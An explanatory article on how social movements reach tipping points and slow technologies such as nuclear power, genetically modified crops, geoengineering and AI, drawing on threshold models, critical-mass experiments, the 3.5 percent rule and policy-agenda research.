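# Tipping points in social movements that constrain technology

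## What it means for a movement to slow a technology

Social movements sometimes slow or stop a technology that has investors, engineers and commercial promise. The movement against nuclear power is the best-known possible example, and the movement against genetically modified crops is another. Such movements tend to grow unevenly. Often a cause stays small for years, then participation jumps within months and governments or companies respond. Researchers call this kind of jump a "tipping point", a term borrowed from mathematics and climate science. Most movements never reach one, and many that do have no visible effect on the technology they oppose. In 2026 the main case is public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI), a technology with very large investment and fast technical progress.

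### Movements, lobbies and products that fail

*The concept of social movement* (Diani, 1992) compares definitions from four schools of sociology and draws a widely used definition from what they have in common. It defines a movement as a network of informal interactions between many individuals, groups or organisations who take part in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity. By this definition, a single organisation such as the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, can be part of the environmental movement but is not a movement itself, however large it is. A coalition whose members cooperate for a particular gain and then go their own ways is not a movement either. A protest against one motorway belongs to a movement only if the protesters see it as part of a wider cause.

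Movements lobby too, but their networks and shared identity distinguish them from a power company that pays lobbyists to obstruct a rival's plant. Diani deliberately left protest out of his definition because some movements work mainly on culture and personal life. Giugni and Grasso, in *Social Movements*, describe movements as engaging primarily, though not exclusively, in protest. Diani's broader definition seems better for technology, since anti-nuclear activists went to court as well as occupying building sites. A shared identity can also outlast campaigns by years, which explains how a movement can seem to disappear and then come back.

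Some movements oppose an industry, and others promote a replacement for it. In *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*, Hess calls the first kind "industrial opposition movements" and contrasts them with movements that promote products such as renewable energy. The campaign against nuclear power is a prominent example of the first kind. Promoting solar panels can also hurt nuclear power, but once the panels are cheaper, the harm comes from ordinary competition.

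Technologies often stall because nobody wants them at the price, and a movement that was protesting at the time may be wrongly credited. To exclude such cases, the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, counts a case as restraint when some actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of the harm to others.

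In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of three of these case studies, AI Impacts gives doubt about who stood to capture the value as the biggest reason to question whether the cases show resistance at all. More nuclear plants would have meant cleaner air, but that benefit goes to millions of people and no utility can sell it. A utility that declined to build for this reason was not resisting a temptation. Some of the value could have been captured, though. AI Impacts estimates in the same summary that replacing coal with nuclear power in the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year. It expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If so, a slowdown in AI would be clearer evidence of restraint, and also harder to bring about.

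### What "constrain" can mean

In the clearest cases, a movement stops a technology entirely. Italy banned nuclear power. Austria completed a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf in 1978, but a referendum that year prevented it from starting.

Delay is more common, often through a moratorium, a temporary ban on an activity such as granting permits or training AI models. Herzog and Parson studied twelve historical moratoria and distinguished those that manage a risk, those that reflect a conflict of principle and those that serve as a bargaining move. A moratorium that waits for safety data has a natural end, but one based on a moral objection may not, so it is hard to tell from the label alone how long a ban will last.

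A cap limits the size or number of projects. For example, a law could forbid training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. A movement can also make a technology more expensive without forbidding anything. AI Impacts argues that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, a strong claim that depends on how much of the increase one attributes to regulation.

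Finally, opposition may only divert a project. Displacement occurs when a blocked project moves to another place, firm or method, so that the total falls by less than what was blocked. If a town defeats a proposed data centre and the developer builds it two counties away, the town has won, but the technology has only been delayed by a few months, perhaps at some expense. Local victories are therefore a poor guide to the total effect.

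One way to estimate the total slowdown is to compare what a country planned with what it built. Kolb did this in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* for the nuclear programmes of 18 rich democracies before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The gap between planned and built capacity includes both cancellations and long delays. But this method assumes that countries would otherwise have built everything they planned, and governments may have dropped some reactors anyway.

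### What makes a change a tipping point

People use "tipping point" for almost any fast change. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, reviewed the term's use across mathematics, climate science, ecology and the social sciences and settled on three properties: a threshold, at which a small further input produces a large change; self-reinforcing feedback, through which the change then drives itself; and persistence, meaning the change does not undo itself when the input goes away.

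The feedback has a simple mathematical form. Let Δx(t) be the change in one round, for instance the number of people who join a movement this month, and let g be the "loop gain", the number of further recruits that each new recruit brings in the next round. Then

Δx(t+1) = g × Δx(t)

Suppose that 1,000 people join after a news story. With g at 0.8 they bring 800 more, who bring 640, and so on, and the total approaches 1,000 / (1 − 0.8) = 5,000. With g at 0.95 the same story yields 20,000. Both are finite, and the movement needs another push to grow further. Once g exceeds 1, each round is larger than the last and growth continues until the movement begins to run out of people to recruit or something else lowers g. (Threshold models explain where g comes from by looking at how many others each person wants to see taking part first.)

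A movement can grow just as large through steady growth, without a tipping point. A group that adds 500 members a year because it hires two organisers a year will eventually be large, but it will stop growing if it stops hiring. Self-reinforcing growth is also not enough on its own to make a tipping point. Abrams and colleagues do not call the spread of smartphones a tipping point because it had network effects and lock-in but no sharp threshold.

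The number of supporters at which a movement tips also depends on several conditions at once, so a percentage from one country and decade can't be assumed to hold in another. Abrams and colleagues give the ecological example of the Amazon rainforest, which may survive 50 percent deforestation under one combination of temperature, rainfall and fire but collapse at 20 percent under another. For a movement, the conditions might include how risky it is to take part, how well sympathisers know one another and how recently something went wrong.

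### Two thresholds

The mobilisation threshold is easily confused with the constraint threshold. The mobilisation threshold is the level of participation above which a movement keeps growing without further outside push, which is where g passes 1 in the notation above. The constraint threshold is the point at which a movement's pressure measurably lowers the rate at which a technology is developed or built, counted for example in reactors, fields, experiments or chips.

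The American nuclear freeze campaign, which sought to halt the nuclear arms race, easily crossed the first threshold. Its 1982 demonstration in New York drew an estimated one million people and was probably the largest ever, according to Giugni's *Useless Protest?* (2007). Politicians soon co-opted the cause, and mobilisation fell as fast as it had risen. The surge was therefore not a complete tipping point under the strict definition, which requires persistence.

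Giugni's wider results suggest that the freeze was not unusual. He compared protests by the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements between 1975 and 1995 with government policy in the same areas, and found that protest had little, if any, effect. Where protest might have had an effect, it needed both political allies inside institutions and favourable public opinion at the same time. However, he measured policy by government spending, which could miss court rulings and refused permits, two ways a movement can stop a reactor.

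A million marchers may not be enough to restrict a technology, partly because the people who can restrict it are seldom the people who march, and they have their own reasons to refuse. Giugni expected the peace movement to have the hardest task of the three movements he studied because it challenged core interests of the state in foreign policy, where other countries limit what a government can do. Sunk investment also matters. Kolb argues that preventing a first nuclear programme, as campaigners tried to do in Denmark and Ireland, should be easier than making a country abandon plants it has already paid for, and he found that the viability of a movement's goals helped determine its impact. Even after a movement wins a restriction, displacement can cancel it.

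A few people in the right positions can also cross the constraint threshold without a mass movement. AI Impacts notes that small advocacy groups stopped outdoor experiments in solar geoengineering. Mass mobilisation is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, although it may be the only route open to people who don't hold such positions.

Once a restriction takes hold, it can start to reinforce itself. In nuclear power, according to AI Impacts, fewer new plants meant less practice in building them, so costs stopped falling as they normally do with experience, and high costs then discouraged further plants. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown them to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because opponents have prevented the experiments. Regulators also have an incentive to favor restriction, since they take the blame for approving something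 harmful and get little credit for approving something good. These feedback loops continue after the protests end, so the lasting part of a tipping point may lie in costs and institutions more than in the movement.

### From concern to counter-pressure

The whole process forms a chain:

concern → participation → influence → restriction → slower technology → counter-pressure

Concern can stay private for a long time. Some people publicly express views they don't hold because of how they expect others to react, which is called preference falsification. This makes a movement's potential support hard to see, even for its organisers. Participation begins when people sign petitions, march, donate, refuse to work on a project or turn up at a planning meeting.

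A trigger event is an accident, scandal or decision after which many people join or take notice of a movement within days or weeks. American antinuclear protest, for example, peaked after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) defines a trigger as the small change that takes a system past its tipping point, which implies that the system was already close. The Three Mile Island accident might have hurt the industry only briefly had it happened five years earlier. AI Impacts is unsure how much such events cause opposition and how much they merely give existing opponents a memorable example to cite.

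Influence means that people with the power to decide, such as legislators, judges, retailers or research funders, act differently because of the movement. Restriction is the resulting law, refusal, cost or professional taboo, which may or may not slow the technology. Counter-pressure comes from companies and governments that stand to lose from the restriction. It can start long before any restriction exists, for example when an industry campaigns to keep concern low.

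Success is rare partly because a movement must get through four steps to turn concern into slower technology. If the chance of success at each step were 50% (a figure invented for illustration), one movement in sixteen would complete all four.

### What drives progress in AI

The term "slower technology" needs explaining in the case of AI. Developers make AI systems by training them. In a training run, which can last months, many specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well on a vast body of examples. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings with the power supply and cooling they need. Data centres also run finished models for customers.

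Progress comes mainly from three sources. Developers spend more on computation. Hardware improves in price-performance, the amount of computation one dollar of hardware buys. And researchers find better algorithms, which get more capability from the same computation. The combined quantity is effective compute, the computation used to develop a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. As a rough formula:

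effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic gain

Because the terms multiply, growth in one can make up for a restriction on another. If a movement halved developers' spending while price-performance doubled, effective compute would not change. A ban on training runs alone would let chip makers and researchers keep working. Their work could create an overhang, which is unused capacity that builds up during a pause and allows fast catch-up afterward.

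Effective compute is an input, and one measure of the output is an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a system with a two-hour time horizon at a 50 percent success rate completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

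AI Impacts gives two reasons why lessons from older technologies may not apply to AI. First, a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction, whereas a data centre that trains an AI model can be hard to tell from one that updates a search engine. Second, two nuclear plants carry roughly twice the risk of one, while a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone. People who fear that outcome could consider a movement a failure even if it achieved as much as the anti-nuclear campaigns did.

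### The main cases

Nuclear power has the longest record, with decades of protest, litigation and regulation, and very different outcomes in neighbouring countries such as France and Italy. Much of the resistance to genetically modified crops, which AI Impacts lists as a candidate case only "in some countries", came from European retailers and regulators, while farmers elsewhere kept planting them. Geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, has hardly left the research stage, although AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that putting reflective particles in the stratosphere would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion by mid-century. Opposition to AI has a physical target in data centres, and residents in the United States contest individual projects before local authorities.

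## How participation becomes self-reinforcing

Many people will join a protest only once enough others have joined. The first ten people outside a factory gate risk arrest or ridicule, but the ten-thousandth runs little risk of either. Each person who joins can therefore lead others to join. Turnout is hard to predict because it depends on how many others each person is waiting for.

### Granovetter's thresholds

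Granovetter (1978) modeled this idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining, as the person sees them, start to exceed the drawbacks. A timid radical and a bold moderate can have the same threshold, so it does not indicate a person's political opinions. Granovetter mostly wrote about riots, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no decision whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others make the same choice, such as going on strike or walking out of a dull lecture.

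In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

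The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people acting in round t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is at or below x. Everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) acts in the next round, so

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

Participation stops changing when F(r) = r, that is, when the share acting equals the share whose threshold is at or below it.

The loop gain g, the number of further recruits that each new recruit brings, is the slope of F at the current level of participation. If 3 percent of a population have thresholds between 10 and 11 percent, then growth from 10 to 11 percent brings in another 3 percent, and g is about 3. In the first crowd, exactly one person has each threshold, so g is exactly 1 and a single missing threshold stops the growth.

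In a second, less contrived example, Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that followed a normal distribution with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. With a standard deviation below about 12.2, participation settled at around six people or fewer. Just above 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. The average person was equally willing in both cases, but the more varied crowd had enough people with low thresholds to raise participation to the point where the majority would join. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in collective action to its distribution. Organisers therefore can't use a poll of average concern about a technology to predict whether a protest against it will spread.

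*Modelling social norms* notes that a population can also have more than one resting point. In an invented town of 1,000 people, a company wants to build a chemical plant. Fifty residents attend every planning meeting regardless of who else comes, 550 would attend if they saw at least 200 people there, and 400 will never attend. Attendance stays at 50 until an accident at a similar plant brings 150 extra people to one meeting. Attendance reaches 200, the town's mobilisation threshold, so 600 people come to the next meeting, and attendance stays at 600 after news coverage of the accident ends. Even if the original 50 lost interest, the other 550 would still see enough people to keep coming.

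Mathematicians call this dependence on history hysteresis, and it makes the change at a tipping point persist. Hysteresis also appears in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping*, which divides people into those certain to act and those who might. In that model, sudden jumps and hysteresis arise when people become active through contact with others.

Chance also matters, so two cities with identical populations could have very different histories. Suppose that a large city has the same even spread of thresholds as the first crowd, and that 100 of its people gather at random. Granovetter calculated a 37 percent chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0, and a further 14 percent chance that one person does but nobody has a threshold of 1 and would follow. So about half of these crowds produce at most one rioter, although the city's population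 as a whole would riot.

A large riot becomes more likely as incidents accumulate. If each incident has a 10 percent chance of setting one off, ten incidents have a 65 percent chance of setting off at least one. Frequent accidents or scandals involving a technology likewise make a movement against it more likely, even if no single event is likely to start one.

Friendships also affect whether people join. In another of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50 percent sees 48 of 100 people acting and stays out. But if the person counts friends twice, and 15 of 20 friends have already joined, the perceived share rises to 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Friendships don't always help participation spread, though. When Granovetter's co-worker added them to the crowd of 100 in simulations, participation usually stopped spreading, and the most common result was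 a single rioter.

### Why sudden mobilisation surprises everyone

The threshold model assumes that people can see how many others are on their side, but often they can't because the others hide their views. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used this to explain why revolutions that look inevitable in hindsight surprised even the people who led them. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he had left the country. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, had privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, did not expect his generation to live to see the Russian revolution that broke out within weeks.

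Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. The public preference depends partly on the rewards and punishments for taking a side, and the rewards of joining a side grow with its size. It also depends on people's dislike of misrepresenting themselves, which grows as their public position moves further from what they believe. A person therefore joins the opposition once it looks large enough, and the more they privately dislike the government, the smaller it needs to be. Kuran thus explains where thresholds like Granovetter's come from.

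In one of Kuran's numerical cases, nobody publicly opposes the government, and this is stable. Yet if people came to believe that more than 20 percent publicly opposed it, the most discontented would speak up first and others would follow, until the whole population publicly opposed the government. Discontent alone would not start this process. In another case, a fifth of the population wants change as strongly as the model allows, and still nobody speaks first. Kuran cites research on France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent.

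People fail to foresee such a change because those with grievances hide them from one another as well as from the police. Afterward they have no reason to hide them, so they speak openly, and historians then find many causes for the change.

The argument is persuasive but hard to test. A country full of secret opponents looks the same from outside as a country with none, and researchers can always infer hidden opposition after a revolt. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) works around this problem by simulating Kuran's theory on a computer and examining which conditions make such cascades more or less likely. Sunstein's *Preference Falsification* (2025) applies the idea much more widely, to large social movements, the Arab Spring and the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump.

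People in a democracy probably conceal their opposition to a technology less than Iranians concealed their political views. Anonymous polls reveal much of what people think about a reactor or an AI company, and few neighbours punish anyone for disliking either. Kuran's mechanism seems more relevant inside firms and professions, where an engineer who objects may lose a job or a grant and does not know how many colleagues agree. On this account, a trigger event mostly adds information about other people. An open letter with a thousand signatures may lead people to participate without changing anyone's view of the technology, because each reader who already objects learns that a thousand others do too.

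### A minority of 25 percent

In the most influential experiment on critical mass (the smallest committed share of a group that can overturn what the rest does), people chose names for faces. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired at random and shown the same face, and each typed a name for it without seeing the other's answer. Both gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they didn't. Players then saw their partner's answer but no one else's, and they did not know how large the group was. Even so, every group soon settled on one name.

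The researchers then had confederates in each group start entering a different name and never give it up. The confederates formed between 15 and 35 percent of a group. In the five groups where they made up less than 25 percent, they failed, and on average only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, most of the other players switched. Minorities of 25 to 27 percent converted between 72 and 100 percent of the other players, and the minority of 31 percent converted all of them. In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

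The largest minority that failed was 21 percent, so the jump occurred somewhere between 21 and 25 percent. The more exact figure of 24.3 percent comes from a model the researchers fitted to the players' behaviour. The experiment had only ten small groups, but their results differed sharply, and the researchers had already predicted a threshold of about 25 percent from data on earlier naming games.

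In the model, each player remembers a fixed number of recent encounters and uses whichever name other players used most often in them. At first everyone remembers only the old name. A player converts when chance meetings with the committed minority make the new name the more common one in memory, and then helps to convert others. With a minority of 25 percent and a memory of 12 encounters, the chance that most of a player's last 12 partners used the new name is about 1.4 percent at any given moment before anyone else has converted. Because players get many rounds, even this small chance can still convert some of them. The chance is about 5 percent with a memory of four and practically zero with a memory of 100.

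Centola and colleagues found that the critical mass rises with the number of past encounters players remember. It exceeds 10 percent when they remember four and reaches 40 percent when they remember 100. The simulation matched the real players best when it assumed a memory of about 12 encounters, and it then correctly predicted 80 percent of their choices. The critical mass stayed constant in simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000. They warn that 25 percent is not a universal value.

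If memory works in a similar way outside the laboratory, a minority should find it easier to change attitudes to a technology while it is new. People who have lived near a power station for thirty years, for example, can remember many uneventful days, which should make their attitudes harder to change. The experiment did not test this.

### Higher and lower thresholds

Unlike Centola's confederates, who had nothing to lose because the researchers had planted them, real instigators suffer losses for going first. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports a larger experiment that included such losses, with 1,020 participants in 54 small "societies", most of them of 20 people.

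Participants repeatedly chose between blue and green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Two partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the society choosing the other colour. Then individuals' rewards gradually switched from blue to green until everyone would have been better off with green. All participants knew this was happening, so hidden preferences could not have held them back.

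Let b be the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and p the maximum penalty for failing to match. The share of people who must abandon blue before everyone else has an incentive to follow is

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

The threshold is 43 percent if the benefit is 14 percent of the penalty, and 30 percent if the benefit is 40 percent of the penalty. Some people will move earlier because they think their example will hasten the change. The model predicts that enough people will do this to reach a threshold of up to about 35 percent, but that if the threshold is higher, the society will stay with blue even though everyone would prefer green. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 96 percent of the societies.

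This 35 percent measures something different from Centola's 25 percent. Centola and colleagues measured how large a committed minority has to be to change a norm. Andreoni and colleagues tested whether enough instigators will come forward unaided, and found that they do when the required share is below about 35 percent. People who went first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. When participants set the penalties themselves, they set them too high and so prolonged a norm that was harming them. Public information could help, because societies were more likely to abandon the old norm if they had a common understanding of the benefits of change.

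Other research gives a wide range of numbers:

- In the simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, nothing spread within 50,000 time steps if the committed minority was below 19 percent of a population of 1,000. Above 25 percent it always spread quickly. In between, the delay depended on how many trend-seeking "explorers" the population contained.
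- *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* compares people who ignore social pressure with people who always oppose whatever is dominant. A population needs only about half as many of the latter to express its changing preferences much better.
- *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites studies with thresholds from 10 to 40 percent, and evidence of thresholds as low as 0.3 percent for changes in English and Spanish usage.
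- In one simple model of imitation that *The emergence of consensus* reviews, a single committed individual can lead everyone else.

The differences arise partly because joining an illegal strike early can be far riskier than adopting a new spelling early. Models also tip more easily when people copy one person at random than when they follow the majority.

### The 3.5 percent rule

The percentage that activists cite most often comes from the work of Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist who worked with Maria Stephan to build a database of mass uprisings. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), the database began with 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had to have at least 1,000 participants and aim to overthrow a regime or, as in India, end foreign rule. Chenoweth and Stephan left out the American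 civil rights movement because it had neither aim. They counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak and without material aid from abroad.

More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had withstood a campaign that mobilised 3.5 percent of the population at its peak. People soon treated the finding as a law. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) summarised it as showing that protests of this size had never failed to bring about change.

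Chenoweth has been more careful about the 3.5 percent figure, describing it in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, first published in 2020, as a statistic about past movements that does not guarantee future success. A movement in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak, and Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as a second exception. Most of the successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent.

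High turnout may not itself cause a movement to succeed. Commons Library, an online collection for activists, quotes Chenoweth's observation that large-scale participation usually has much broader public support behind it. A government that yields when 3.5 percent of the population is on the streets may be responding to the majority who support the protesters from home. A movement that reached the same turnout through good logistics, without that support, would probably have less success.

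Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful, with 65 percent succeeding in the 1990s but less than 34 percent since 2010. Chenoweth attributes this partly to security forces no longer changing sides and to movements relying too heavily on street protests, which are now easy to organise online. Threshold models offer a possible reason why that ease matters. When joining is easier, more people join, but each person's participation reveals less about what they would be willing to risk next.

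Centola's 25 percent and Chenoweth's 3.5 percent measure different things. Centola's figure is the share of people who must hold out permanently to change what the others do, so it concerns how a behaviour spreads. Chenoweth's figure relates the share of the population that turned out at one peak event to whether a ruler gave way, so it is closer to a constraint threshold than a mobilisation threshold. In the United States, 3.5 percent is nearly 12 million people. The nuclear freeze march of 1982 drew about 0.4 percent of the population at the time.

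No part of the database concerns technology policy, and it isn't obvious whether movements to restrict a technology need larger or smaller crowds to succeed. A government can restrict a technology and stay in office, so it might concede to a smaller crowd. But it also has less to fear from refusing, because the crowd isn't threatening to remove it.

### Whether "social tipping point" is overused

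With thresholds that range from 0.3 to 40 percent, almost any rapid change could count as a tipping point after the fact. The political scientist Manjana Milkoreit raised a similar objection in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023), a review of research on social tipping as a solution to climate change. She argued that researchers often apply the label too early, without defining it or showing that a tipping process took place. Using the label loosely could also do practical harm, because campaigners who think society is close to tipping may neglect the slow work of organising.

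Some researchers keep the concept of critical mass despite the wide range of observed thresholds. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions* treats it as a reasonable abstraction for real social systems. Others, including Abrams and colleagues, have tightened the definition to require a threshold, self-reinforcing feedback, and persistence. Centola's groups met the first two conditions, but the confederates kept playing until the end, so nobody knows whether the change would have persisted without them. The 3.5 percent rule is a correlation between turnout and outcome, so it meets none of the three.

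The best reply to Milkoreit is probably the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, because the researchers predicted which societies would tip and which would not. They could do so only because they set the benefits and penalties themselves. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows b or p with any precision, and the direction of cause is often unclear. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that legislation can trigger a change in norms but may itself result from changing attitudes and growing social pressure. Milkoreit's criticism therefore still applies to most historical cases, including movements against technologies. One can reasonably say that participation in such a movement reinforced itself for a time, but hardly any case provides the evidence needed to show that the movement had a tipping point at some percentage.

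### A technology has an owner

The biggest obstacle to applying the experiments to movements that oppose technologies is that a technology's owners profit from it and can spend money to keep it. The experiments involved naming faces, and nobody profits from one name over another.

Centola and colleagues considered resistance to change in a variant of their model where everyone values the old convention twice as much as the new one. A committed minority only slightly larger than in the original model can still win. That is encouraging for movements against a popular technology, but the variant represents resistance as a mild preference that everyone shares, whereas an owner's resistance is concentrated. A company with billions invested in reactors or AI chips behaves like a committed minority on the other side, because it won't switch however many others do. It may also recruit employees,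 suppliers and host towns whose income depends on it, leaving fewer people who might join the movement as it grows.

An owner can also change the payoffs, which the players in these experiments could do only in the one condition where they set the penalties. Suppose the benefit of abandoning a technology is 40 percent of the penalty for standing out. The formula of Andreoni and colleagues then gives a tipping threshold of 30 percent, low enough for people to abandon the technology unaided. If the owner halves the benefit, for example by paying residents or fixing the worst fault, the threshold rises to 40 percent and the same population keeps the technology. Doubling the penalty for dissent has the same effect, and neither step requires the owner to persuade anyone that the technology is good.

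Kuran's model fits this situation better than the others because it includes an incumbent with a fixed programme that rewards its supporters. It also weights people by their influence, so a small but influential group can bring about a revolution. A regulator or a leading chip designer would carry far more weight than a marcher. That would help explain how small groups stopped geoengineering experiments.

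The models apply most directly where the technology depends on many people who watch one another, such as scientists deciding whether a type of experiment is respectable, or supermarkets deciding whether to stock a product that their competitors have dropped. Each loses something by differing from the others, as the players in the naming game did. The models apply less directly to a decision to build a data centre, because the developer needs land, power, permits and money but does not need to match anyone's opinion. In the naming game, the convention had changed by definition once most players had switched. But a technology's owner can go on building after most of a country has turned against it, for as long as investors, customers and officials still cooperate.

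## How a movement grows and gains political influence

To slow a technology, a movement has to influence the investors, officials and customers that the technology's owner depends on, and it usually has to grow first.

### What a movement needs before it can grow

Anger only partly explains why movements grow. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, assumed that nearly every society has enough discontent to supply a movement, and that a movement's growth depends on whether anyone has the money, staff and contacts to organise it. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article from the research group Social Change Lab published in Waging Nonviolence, lists grievances as one of five ingredients, alongside trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources and political opportunities. When the article appeared in mid-2025, grievances about AI were scattered,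 and most people liked the tools more than they feared them.

Organisation matters partly because people join through people they know. In 1964 American civil rights groups recruited students to spend a dangerous summer registering Black voters in Mississippi. *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (McAdam, 1986) compared the students who went with those who applied and then withdrew. The two groups believed in the cause about equally, but those who went knew more of the other participants and had more experience of activism. This fits the threshold models, in which a friend who has already joined influences a person's decision more than a stranger who has. A group that has met every week for two years has many such friendships, which a new group could not form in the week after an accident.

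A movement also has to describe its problem in a way that makes people act, which sociologists call framing. *Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization* (Snow and Benford, 1988) divides framing into three tasks, which are saying what is wrong and who is to blame, saying what should be done, and giving people a reason to take part. Opponents of a reactor could point to the reactor itself as the problem, while opponents of AI blame it for lost jobs, copied artwork, water use and possible human extinction, and someone who cares about one of these may think another is silly.

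Giugni's results suggest that protest rarely changes policy without allies inside institutions, but these allies are what movements have the least control over. A legislator who privately agrees with a movement takes a risk by being the only one to say so. The risk falls if colleagues agree too, or if voters keep writing to their offices.

### Why most trigger events fade

A trigger event can bring in thousands of people at once, but they tend to leave. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how this happens. At first, experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some become discouraged, others get bored, and attention shifts to a newer issue. After that, the problem gets only occasional attention, although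 agencies and programmes founded during the alarm often survive.

Downs expected this cycle for problems that directly hurt only a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are too dull to hold public attention for long. AI clearly benefits powerful companies, but it may escape the cycle for a while because new systems and incidents keep it in the news.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) examined how Congress responded to hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called these "focusing events" if they were sudden and fairly rare, harmed or threatened an identifiable place or group, and became known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Earthquakes and hurricanes can do similar damage, but they led to different discussions in Congress. Seismologists and engineers had an organised programme to promote, so they used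 each earthquake to press for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and the discussion centred on relief for the victims. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups were ready with demands, and a year later Congress passed an oil pollution law after more than a decade of deadlock.

An invented example shows why preparation matters. Suppose a scandal leads 1,000 people to contact a group, and half of those still waiting for a role lose interest each week. If volunteers can find roles for 100 newcomers a week, the group places 100 in each of the first three weeks and 37 in the fourth, for a total of 337 new members. If they can place 400 a week, the group gains 700 members and has more people to respond to the next scandal.

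### How attention becomes policy

Legislators cannot follow every issue, so they leave most to specialists. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones (1993) argued that a small circle of officials, legislators and companies often controls an issue for decades, an arrangement they called a policy monopoly. The rules limit who may take part, and a favourable public image gives outsiders little reason to interfere.

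A policy monopoly can break up quickly once the image changes. Opponents look for a "venue" (a body with authority over the issue, such as a court, another legislative committee or a town council) where the small circle has less control. Proceedings there produce more bad news, which further damages the image and attracts other legislators who see something to gain. This growth reinforces itself as protest participation does, but with institutions joining instead of individuals.

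Baumgartner and Jones's best-known example is civilian nuclear power in the United States. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and a single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, dominated its oversight. Baumgartner and Jones measured the industry's image from the titles of articles listed in an index of American magazines. They coded a title as favourable if an industry executive would have been pleased to see it. Favourable titles dominated in the 1950s. Around the end of the 1960s coverage increased, and unfavourable titles overtook favourable ones and stayed ahead.

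Congressional hearings were also few and mostly friendly while the Joint Committee was in charge. From the late 1960s they multiplied, became more critical and spread to other committees. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry had already lost its favourable image and its ally in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and orders for new reactors had collapsed. If the same accident had happened in 1959, the Joint Committee would probably have run the inquiry.

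The data can't establish that bad publicity caused the political change. Rising construction costs could have hurt both the industry's image and its standing in Congress, and an article's title is a crude guide to its content. But the timing is evidence against the popular view that one accident turned the country against nuclear power.

Baumgartner and Jones also corrected Downs, arguing that attention leaves behind institutions whose character depends on the mood at the time. Enthusiasm leads governments to found agencies that promote a technology, as it did with nuclear power after World War II, while alarm tends to break such agencies up. AI in 2026 is attracting both enthusiasm and alarm, so governments may build institutions to promote it and institutions to restrain it at the same time.

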